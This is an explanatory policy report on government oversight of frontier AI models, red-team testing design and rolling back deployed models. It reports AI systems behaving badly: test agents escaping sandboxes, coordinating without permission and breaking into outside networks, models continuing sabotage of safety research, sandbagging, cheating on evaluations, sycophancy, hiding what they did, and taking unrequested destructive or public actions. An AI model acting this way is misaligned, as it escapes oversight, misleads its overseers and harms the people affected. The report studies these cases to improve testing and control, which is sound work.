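The first commitment closely resembles the early access that the June order left to companies' discretion. Anthropic describes the commitments as partly a continuation of nearly two years of joint testing, so it is hard to say how much the export controls added. Kessler described a clearer effect on other companies, telling the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's voluntary path.

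### OpenAI's staged release

Two White House offices then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, citing security concerns. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the model's "Mythos-like" capability was the reason.

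OpenAI began previewing GPT-5.6 on 26 June with around 20 companies. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave customers' names to the government and received feedback on them. The company had thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected officials to approve each customer, according to *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (Axios, 2026). OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

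CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a "green light", and OpenAI released the model two days later. A White House official objected to that description in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

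The official was legally right about GPT-5.6, since no order prevented OpenAI from launching it. But the request came less than two weeks after Anthropic had lost its newest models, and OpenAI had good reason to think that Commerce could do the same again. OpenAI might have accepted some delay even without that threat, though. It had been previewing the model with officials for about a month, starting before the action against Anthropic.

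The wait between preview and general release was only 13 days, but CAISI had just a couple of models to examine.

### The unpublished framework

The June order gave agencies 60 days to design a regular process, and the White House said on 3 August that they had met the deadline. It showed the framework to selected companies the next day but did not let them scan or photograph it, according to Axios' September *Scoop* (2026).

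Sources described some of the framework's contents to Axios. According to its August *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". The thresholds and the list of trusted partners were still unknown to the public and much of the industry, according to Fortune (2026). Start-ups that haven't seen the thresholds can't plan around them as they could around a known limit such as 10²⁶ FLOP, which they can check their own models against.

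There is a reasonable argument for keeping the test questions secret, because if the questions were public, developers could train their models to pass and attackers could learn which abilities worry the government. That argument doesn't support withholding the deadlines, the names of the decision-makers or the procedure for challenging a decision.

The framework also leaves out open models. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for leading Chinese open models. Their developers have little reason to seek Washington's approval. But American open models are excluded too, so a company could avoid review by publishing a model's weights, the one form of release that officials can't reverse.

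Approval before release also does little to control what happens inside a laboratory. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment during an internal evaluation and broke into another company's network, according to a letter from five senators published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026). Axios found that the final framework did not include a process for companies to publicly report incidents that models cause before release.

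### Licensing in all but name?

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing. It says the president has taken control of what standards models must meet, who gets early access and when companies may release them, without explicit authority from Congress. It also argues that the export controls on Anthropic serve as a threat to any company that refuses to comply.

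The think tank's main concern is that an administration could abuse a secret process. In its hypothetical examples, an administration gives one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the other, or holds back a company whose rival the president's family has invested in. The Center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model. It wants Congress to make that power subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

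The administration argues that companies choose whether to take part, that the June order disclaims licensing, and that officials intervened because a few models had unusually dangerous cyber abilities. Kessler also told the committee that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security. A flexible process has advantages when models change every few months.

The label fits Anthropic's case better than OpenAI's. From 12 to 30 June, Anthropic needed a licence to serve foreign users, although Commerce imposed the requirement after release. OpenAI didn't need a licence but acted much like an applicant for one. The Center is persuasive about the pressure on both companies, but two interventions in one month are weaker evidence that every frontier developer now needs permission.

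In their letter of 3 August, Senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff and three other Democrats focused more on the missing rules than on the label. They asked which standards and legal powers officials were using, who made the decisions, and how a company could respond to the evidence or appeal. They also asked how the government would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability, the question on which Anthropic and Sacks had disagreed. They warned that customers might turn to Chinese models if access to American ones could end without notice, and asked for answers within 30 days.

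### The White House Accord

The administration next reached another voluntary agreement, an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with Trump on 29 September (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). At the time, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

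The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

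Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the audits themselves have no deadline. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract, even if the auditor had not yet examined anything. The published commitments also don't make any release depend on an auditor's findings. If an auditor reported a dangerous model in February, officials would still have to persuade the company to hold it back or find another legal power to stop its release.

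## What would structured red-team testing have to show?

Officials have to decide which tests count before they can base a licence on the results. The U.S. House of Representatives text of the AI Kill Switch Act defines red-teaming as structured adversarial testing that simulates real-world conditions in a controlled environment to find an AI system's flaws, including harmful outputs, unforeseen behaviour and ways to misuse the system.

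Control keeps a dangerous model away from the public during the test. Realistic conditions make it more likely that the results will hold after release, and an adversarial tester looks for failures instead of checking that ordinary requests work. Control and realism conflict, though, because an agent needs internet access to work as it would for a customer, and with that access it can do real damage.

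The bill would not require red-teaming. It defines the term only to exclude test events from the incidents that companies must report and that can lead to a shutdown order. It has no rules on how thorough a test must be or what counts as a pass.

The European Union has gone much further. Its AI Act legally requires companies to evaluate the most powerful general-purpose models. They can meet this duty by following the voluntary Code of Practice or show compliance by other means, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Code's section on these evaluations, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, treats red-teaming as one of several methods. Others include sets of questions, simulations and human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help.

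Under the Code, a test must measure what it is meant to measure, its results must hold outside the test, and other researchers must be able to reproduce them. A company that signs the Code may release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, and it must send its reasoning to the EU's AI Office before the release. The company itself judges whether the risks are acceptable, so the Code requires testing but not a licence.

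### A test programme, step by step

Suppose a company wants to sell an agent that handles invoices. The agent can read a customer's email, look up orders and pay suppliers up to €5,000 at a time. The company and its results are invented, but the steps follow the Code fairly closely.

The testers first choose which harms to look for. The Code names four that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For this agent, the testers would add a more ordinary harm, in which a criminal emails a false invoice and the agent pays it. The Code also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

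The team then sets the pass and fail levels before seeing any results. It might decide not to release the agent if it pays even one false invoice in 300 attempts. If the team waited until a week before the launch, it would be under pressure to dismiss a failed trial as a fluke. The Code calls for measurable risk tiers based on the model's capabilities, plus a safety margin for errors in the tests and later improvements to the model. A licensing regulator would need common levels, because each company defines its own tiers under the Code and two companies could reach opposite decisions from the same result.

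Next, the testers draw out the model's full ability, a step known as elicitation. They use the version with the fewest safeguards, give it good tools and plenty of computing time, and sometimes train it further on the task. The Code requires them to at least match what a realistic attacker could do. They also have to watch for sandbagging, where the model deliberately underperforms. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests, about as long as the 30 days of government access in the June executive order.

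After that, the testers put the safeguards back and attack them. They report these results separately, because a safeguard can suddenly fail when someone finds a new way around it. Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards by its third day on sale. If the invoice model could plan a major fraud without its safeguards, the company would rely entirely on them after release and should test them much harder than if the model lacked that ability.

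The next step is to test the whole agent, with the tools and permissions it will have in use but with dummy bank accounts. A model that refuses to write a fraudulent invoice might still pay one that arrives by email. The trials also need to last long enough to expose problems. In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, its models broke into real systems during tests. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so ten-minute trials would probably have missed the problem.

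Some of the tasks should have no permitted solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test with 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever answered correctly. When agents taking that test broke into another company's systems, 93% of the tasks they had been discussing with each other were among those 198. Testers could give the invoice agent a bill that its rules don't allow it to approve and see whether it stops and asks for help.

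The report should give the number of trials and failures, the range of failure rates consistent with them, and the conditions the team did not test. The Code is lax here because it lets a company describe a risk with a word such as "moderate". A regulator can't tell from that word whether the company ran 30 trials or 30,000.

Finally, the team repeats the tests when something changes. The Code calls for lighter tests at set points, which a company can define by training compute, user access or the tools available to the model. If the company raised the agent's payment limit from €5,000 to €500,000, the weights would be the same, but one mistake could cost 100 times as much, so the old pass level would no longer make sense.

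### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose the invoice agent goes through 300 trials and pays no false invoices. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If that rate is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% gives the usual 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or just under 1%

In other words, an agent with a failure rate of 1% or more would get through 300 trials without a failure less than 5% of the time. A handy approximation for the bound is 3 divided by the number of clean trials. Lower bounds quickly become expensive:

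| Upper bound on the failure rate | Clean trials needed | Time with 100 copies running at once, one hour per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1 hour |
| 1% | 299 | 3 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 30 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 12.5 days |
| One in a million | About 3 million | 3.4 years |

A 1% failure rate would be poor for this agent. If criminals sent 100,000 false invoices to its customers, it could pay 1,000 of them and lose up to €5 million. Passing the test also doesn't show that the rate is far below 1%, because an agent that fails 0.5% of the time has about a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure.

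One failure in the 300 trials would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%. To get back to 1%, the team would need a total of 473 trials with no other failure. It could fix the fault instead, but it would then have to test on new invoices, because the fix might work only on the old ones.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble future use. If the team tried 30 different invoices ten times each, it would learn about only 30 kinds. If the agent responds to each one the same way every time, the upper bound for a new kind is nearly 10%.

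Adversaries weaken the bound further because they don't pick their attempts at random. Suppose each attempt on the agent has a 0.2% chance of success, well within the bound. A criminal who makes 1,000 independent attempts has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once, and can then reuse the invoice that worked and sell the method to others. The agent's failure rate on that invoice may be close to 100%.

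A test result can also become meaningless when conditions change. After its July incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model would compromise the computer systems around it. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software. A company that tested only that set-up could badly underestimate the risk from a customer who used different instructions and software.

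The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has also found differences between models under changed conditions. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes its method, in which a model plays a research assistant inside an AI company and testers look for sabotage of safety research. In a later round, UK AISI checked whether models would continue a sabotage attempt. Claude Mythos Preview actively did so 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4%, Opus 4.6 3%, and Opus 4.7 never. The institute urged caution about these results, partly because the tests covered few kinds of bad behaviour. Distinguishing reliably between true rates of 3% and 4% would take about 5,300 trials of each model, so a regulator should give little weight to small gaps like these.

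### Who should run the tests

Developers have the best access to a model. They can test unfinished versions, read its recorded reasoning and ask the people who trained it. But they also lose money if the model fails, and they may not test for weaknesses they don't expect. Anthropic has skilled testers, but its pre-release audits did not reveal the behaviour behind its 2026 incidents.

IVOs, the licensed auditors in several US bills, do not exist yet. The nearest current example is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models by agreement with their developers. Its access has varied widely. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent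 evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access".

With better access, METR learned more, but it could not publish all of it. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said the redactions were meant to withhold information that could help other AI developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions leave outsiders relying on METR's judgement. A licensing law could give the regulator the full evidence and the public a shorter version.

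Wider access also gives thieves another target. METR (2026) reported in an August security update that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public models, and in May attackers probed its systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information. An auditor that held unreleased models or detailed records of their weaknesses would have to be about as secure as the developer.

Government evaluators don't depend on fees from the companies, and they can use classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. They may face political pressure instead, a serious worry after the unpublished reviews of 2026. Their skill depends largely on hiring. UK AISI has studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter attribute the institute's expertise to higher pay, faster recruitment and direct approaches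 to leading researchers. They wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, even though they expected the chapter to cover only 5 to 15 companies.

| Tester | Access | Independence | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Full | Weak, since it profits from a pass | High, but it may overlook its own mistakes |
| Licensed auditor | Depends on the law; voluntary evaluators need the company's consent | Better, unless the company chooses and pays the auditor | Varies, with few qualified people to hire |
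| Government evaluator | By agreement in the UK; the EU can demand access to models | Free of company fees but open to political pressure | High at UK AISI; elsewhere depends on pay and recruitment |

The best arrangement is probably for the developer to run the full programme and for outsiders to repeat a sample of it and add tests the developer has not seen. The Code already requires outside evaluators for most new models, but a company can go ahead without them if it searches early, finds nobody qualified and allows for the extra uncertainty. For a licence, it would be safer to wait until a qualified evaluator is available.

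### When a model recognises the test

Models can often tell that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. O'Brien warns in *Evaluation Awareness* that some models may then adjust their answers to look less capable or better behaved than they are. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases. This makes good behaviour in the test much less informative, though it doesn't prove that the model would behave worse elsewhere.

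More trials won't solve this problem, because if a model behaves well when it suspects a test, 30,000 trials will have the same flaw as 300. The problem may be worst where the stakes are highest. Anthropic found this suspicion in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behaviour tests for the earlier Mythos Preview. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that it was more common in tests of resistance to shutdown and of highly autonomous work.

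A developer shouldn't be able to dismiss a failed test just because the model wrote that nothing in it was real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated an incident in which Mythos 5 had targeted real people during a test. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators count such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

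Cheating is another source of error, because a model that finds the answer key can look more skilled than it is. The Decoder reports that every frontier model that took UK AISI's cybersecurity tests tried to cheat. UK AISI uses an automated monitor to spot cheating but treats its counts as minimums because the monitor can miss cases. Testers therefore need to read a sample of the full records as well as the scores.

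### When the test itself causes harm

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. It had reduced their safeguards for the test and meant to keep them off the internet. The agents got out, coordinated with one another without permission, and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing company, to look for solutions to the test. They obtained some private data there and later gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products.

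OpenAI had missed earlier signs. One of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was. The company made repairs and restarted the tests. The break-in at Hugging Face began around 10 July, and OpenAI's security monitoring did not flag it until 19 July. By then Hugging Face had already detected the activity on its systems, stopped it and announced it publicly. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July and called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident" (OpenAI, 2026).

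The company then locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning during much of its training and testing. When the most severe alerts go off, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, carried out a separate inquiry, published as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

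House lawmakers introduced the AI Kill Switch Act within days of OpenAI's disclosure, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The bill might not cover a repeat of the incident, because its text, dated 13 July, excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". A regulator could argue that the exemption ends when a model leaves the controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a company could argue that the exemption still applies. Congress could settle this by limiting the exemption to events that stay inside the test.

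OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left them connected. The company stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day the review began. The two affected organisations that it reached had not noticed anything.

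In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, among records that its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no others as serious. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, but by September it had concluded that the models had disregarded evidence that they were on the real internet and pursued their tasks recklessly.

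Anthropic then built a simulated version of the most worrying case. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of trials, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts real behaviour. The improvement is encouraging, but a 30% rate would still clearly fail any sensible pass mark. The company added tests for this behaviour, tightened its monitoring and agreed to give METR wide access to investigate independently.

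UK AISI, a government tester, also had an accident. It deliberately allowed internet access in its cybersecurity tests until summer 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. The institute says no real-world harm resulted, and it has since strengthened its isolation and monitoring. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

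These accidents are a good reason to regulate the tests themselves. A licensing rule that required more testing of models with weakened safeguards, but set no security standards for the testers, could increase the danger. At a minimum, someone other than the test's designer should check that the environment is sealed, and someone with the authority to stop the run should be watching it. Testers also need to simulate the internet more convincingly, or they will learn little about agents that use the real one.

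### What a pass can justify

If the invoice agent passes, the company has reasonable grounds for a limited release. It could offer the tested version to a few dozen customers, keep the €5,000 limit and have a person review unusual payments. Real use would provide evidence that the tests could not, including attacks the testers had not thought of. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly argues that oversight should shift towards staged release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. A regulator following that advice would license the agent for a fixed period and require new tests if its weights, tools or permissions changed.

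The same pass would not justify publishing the weights. Anyone who downloaded them could remove the safeguards, so the 300 clean trials would no longer apply. The elicitation tests would be more relevant, because the model had few safeguards and the testers tried to draw out its full capabilities. If it still couldn't help much with a serious attack, the case for open release would be considerably stronger, though later training or better tools might change the result.

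Passing these tests would not show that the model is safe in general. A pass covers only the harms the testers chose and the conditions they managed to reproduce, and it is valid only if the model did not behave better because it recognised the test. A pass may be enough to approve a hosted service that the company can withdraw within hours. It is much weaker support for giving an agent control of a power grid, where the first failure after release could cause serious harm before the company can withdraw the model.

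## How is a deployed model rolled back?

A company that finds a fault in a released model seldom has to withdraw it entirely. If it hosts the model itself, it can block a customer, slow the service for all users, turn off a feature or restore an earlier version. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) named these measures and described how to prepare for them, adapting much of the procedure from cybersecurity incident response. The plan covers only models that the developer still controls access to. The paper calls the same restrictions "largely unenforceable" for downloadable weights.

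### From a blocked account to a shutdown

The ladder below combines their list with the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, from the mildest measure to the most severe.

| Correction | What the company does | What customers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Limit some users | Blocks suspicious accounts, or keeps access only for approved ones | Access, for those it blocks |
| Throttle | Caps requests per hour, users or computing power | Speed, especially for agents that make many requests |
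| Disable a capability | Turns off a tool such as web browsing, or filters certain outputs | One function |
| Return to an earlier version | Replaces the faulty model with an older one | Improvements made since then |
| Suspend | Stops the service until it has a fix | Everything, for a while |
| Shut down | Takes the model off the market, and in extreme cases destroys it | Everything, perhaps for good |

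A company can combine these options. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a developer raises its hourly limit on requests, which makes agents built on its model much more useful. Some users then use these agents in a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The developer restores the old limit for everyone except safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, and lifts it several months later.

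The AI Kill Switch Act, which is still a House bill, includes a "graduated deployment-corrections framework" with most of these steps. Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security "shall" require companies to be able to stop inference, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. The Secretary only has to "consider" requiring the graduated framework, which includes throttling, disabling capabilities and moving dependent operations to a backup system or earlier version. After considering rollback, the Secretary could lawfully decide not to require companies to keep an older model ready to run.

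The Secretary would also have to consider whether a correction could disrupt critical infrastructure. This risk seems a strong reason to require rollback, since losing a new model would be less disruptive for a power company that can switch to an older one.

### How OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives this timeline:

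- On Thursday 24 April, the company began releasing the update, and it finished the next day.
- By Sunday 27 April, after two days of watching how people used it, the company had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with each conversation.
- On Monday 28 April, it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

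The Sunday fix was quick because it changed only text, and OpenAI says it reduced much of the harm. Replacing the model took longer because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. Many users had the update for about four days.

OpenAI had first tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its automated tests looked good too, but none of the tests it used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, and the company released it anyway.

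One likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI also uses such ratings to judge its small trials, so the trial probably had the same bias. Adding more users to the trial would not have helped much unless OpenAI had also measured something else.

### What has to be ready beforehand

An old version costs little to store. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on one large disk. The company should also keep the system prompt, filters and connecting software from the same period, because the old model may behave differently with newer versions of these.

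Keeping the old version ready to serve customers is more expensive than storing its weights. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT in February 2026, developers could still use them through its API, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model*. But companies replace models quickly. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that the company was already planning to retire that model in November, less than five months after its general release. A developer can keep a retired model's weights, but it will probably be using the servers for the successor.

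Suppose a company has 1,000 servers and needs 800 at its busiest hour, so it can take 200 out of service at a time. If each batch needs 30 minutes to finish its current work, load the old weights and pass a check, the company can roll back all five batches in two and a half hours. But the older version may need more computing per answer. If it needs 50% more, the company would need 1,200 servers at its busiest hour and would have to turn away one request in six.

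Staged release keeps server capacity available for a rollback and limits the harm from a faulty version. A company that gives a new version to 1% of its users still runs the old one on nearly all its servers. If users hold 100 million conversations a day and a fault affects one in 10,000, the 1% stage produces about 100 bad conversations a day, compared with 10,000 after full release. The 1% stage would probably miss a fault that affects one conversation in 100 million. A company can also stage a release by choosing the users, as Google did when it gave Gemini 4 Argon a limited release and withheld it from the public, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

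For monitoring, the company must set triggers in advance, and a badly chosen trigger can fire late. In another scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a model begins to hijack other customers' requests at 1 am to gain computing power. The company's software cuts off most customers when users mark 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. About 15% of answers are wrong in the first hour, but people see only a tenth of these because the rest go straight to other software. Even if everyone who saw a bad answer marked it, the rate would be only 1.5% of all answers, and it would not reach 3% until an hour later, when about 30% of answers were wrong. Triggers based on actions, such as the number of payments or deletions per minute, would be better for agents, whose work people may not read at all.

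Someone must also have the authority to act. By 5 am in the scenario, staff have found the hijacking, but the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The leader of the security team consults the company's written plan and shuts the model down without asking them. The paper also describes Toyota's production lines, where any worker can pull a cord to stop work. That arrangement suits mild corrections, because a false alarm does little harm. A shutdown could cut off thousands of businesses, so fewer people should be able to order one, but at least one of them must be available at any hour.

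Customers need to know in advance how a rollback will affect them. O'Brien and colleagues propose that the company contact safety-critical customers first, then other businesses, then individual subscribers. Contracts should permit corrections and exempt them from guarantees of continuous service, or the company may face pressure to restore a dangerous model. A hospital might fall back on an older model, ordinary software or its own staff. It should practise the switch, since people who have left a task to an AI system for two years may be slow to do it by hand.

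### Waymo and the freeways

From 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways but let them continue on city streets. Three of the cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and another had apparently tried to get past a police traffic break, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The ban covers both commercial service and driverless testing, and will last until Waymo shows the department that it has fixed the problem. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

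The DMV chose the third rung of the ladder, disabling a capability, after gentler measures had failed. Waymo's cars had driven into construction zones in May, and the restrictions and repairs that followed did not prevent the November incidents. The department could remove the riskiest part of the service and leave passengers with most of the rest, without having to decide whether the cars were safe everywhere.

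The DMV could do this because state law already requires a permit for driverless cars, and the department can add conditions to it. It also helps that a car's software can easily tell a freeway from a city street. A language model's abilities are harder to separate. Finding a software flaw to repair takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit, so a filter that blocks attackers will also block some defenders. Taking away an agent's payment tool or web access is closer to the Waymo case, because a tool has a clear boundary.

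### Withdrawing new models and old ones

Companies have withdrawn new products quickly. Microsoft pulled its Tay chatbot after 16 hours, and Meta pulled Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues point out that few customers depended on either. *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) describes an AI feature in Google Earth that lasted a day in summer 2026 and a Meta photo tool on Instagram that lasted a week. Probably few customers depended on those either. Fable 5 was also new when Anthropic withdrew it in June.

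Stopping a model before release is easier still. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, and no customer had to change anything. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model was not always honest about what it had done and would carry on with a task without asking the user's permission.

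An established model is harder to withdraw. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it within 24 hours after users protested, according to Sources' *OpenAI’s 4o Valentine’s breakup*. Sam Altman wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology, as Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports. If OpenAI had removed the model for safety reasons, it would have faced the same protests but had more reason to resist them.

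### Undoing what an agent did

A rollback changes what a model will do next but has no effect on emails the model has already sent or payments it has already made.

Suppose the company in the testing example later lets its invoice agent send emails and edit supplier records. At 9:00 one morning, the company installs an update that makes the agent pay some invoices twice and accept forged ones. Staff notice at 11:00 and restore the previous version by 11:30. By then, the agent has ordered 60 faulty payments of €3,000 each, changed 1,200 supplier records and sent 400 emails. The company holds every payment for an hour before sending it.

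| What the agent did | What the company can restore | What it can only correct or compensate | What is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 payments, €180,000 | 24 payments still on hold, €72,000 | 30 duplicate payments, €90,000, which suppliers can refund; 6 payments to criminals, €18,000, which it may have to make good itself | Criminals may keep the €18,000 |
| 1,200 changed records | 1,150 records, from a log of the old values | Losses to anyone who relied on the wrong records | Decisions that people made from them and can't reverse |
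| 400 emails | None | 390 with wrong payment dates, which it can correct | 10 that revealed one supplier's prices to a competitor |

The other 50 records need checking by hand because staff have edited them since. The company could instead reload the previous night's backup, but that would also erase everything staff entered that morning. A log that shows who made each change, and what the record contained before, lets the company reverse only the agent's work.

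The hold on payments was too short. At 24 payments an hour, a one-hour hold left only 24 to cancel. A three-hour hold would have let the company cancel all 60, because it took two and a half hours to notice the fault and switch versions. Suppliers would dislike waiting three hours for every payment, so the company might hold only large payments and those to new accounts.

Some failures happen too fast for any monitoring team to stop. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that in April 2026 a coding agent in Cursor, a programming tool, deleted a company's database in nine seconds. Rolling back the model after that would have been useless. The best protection is a backup that the agent has no permission to access, and a rule that a person must approve large deletions.

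Publication is the hardest action to reverse. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 OpenAI agents found information on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's website and posted it elsewhere online without being instructed to. The information was already public, so posting it did little harm. If it had been confidential, OpenAI could have deleted the agents' posts but not copies made by other people.

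Money can cover part of a loss, but it can't make stolen data private again. In November 2026 Meta employees complained that Muse, the company's personal agent, had made a booking nobody requested, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Staffers Say Muse AI Agent Made Unauthorized Booking* (2026). A user can often cancel a booking for a fee, which a developer could refund. Larger losses may end up in court, which can award damages. California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) raises the question of who should pay for the clean-up.

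A company also has to stop the agent's unfinished work before it restores an older model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) describes scheduled tasks that can start when an email arrives, and a browser that may stay signed in to websites between tasks. If the invoice agent's queue still contained a forged invoice at 11:30, the older version might pay it. The company should first pause the queue, sign the agent out of its accounts and check which instructions came from the faulty version.

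### When the older version is worse

Developers often release an update because the previous model had a problem. Mythos 5.1, for example, behaved dangerously much less often than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's simulated break-in. If the company had found an unrelated fault in Mythos 5.1 and rolled back to Mythos 5, it could have made the dangerous behaviour much more common.

The older model may have the same fault. In the computing-power scenario in *Deployment Corrections*, the company keeps its earlier models switched off until it knows whether they could behave the same way. In another scenario, attackers learn to get past one model's safeguards, and other developers have to ask whether their own models are vulnerable. A rollback is most useful when the company knows that the latest change caused the problem, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update. If the cause is unknown, suspending the model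 is safer, though it disrupts customers more.

A rollback may break software built on the new version. Suppose an insurer sends 400-page claims to a model that can read 500 pages at once, and the previous version can read only 200. After a rollback, the insurer's program might fail or, worse, drop half of each claim without anyone noticing at first. Customers can guard against this by also testing their programs on the older version, but few will unless the developer commits to keeping it available.

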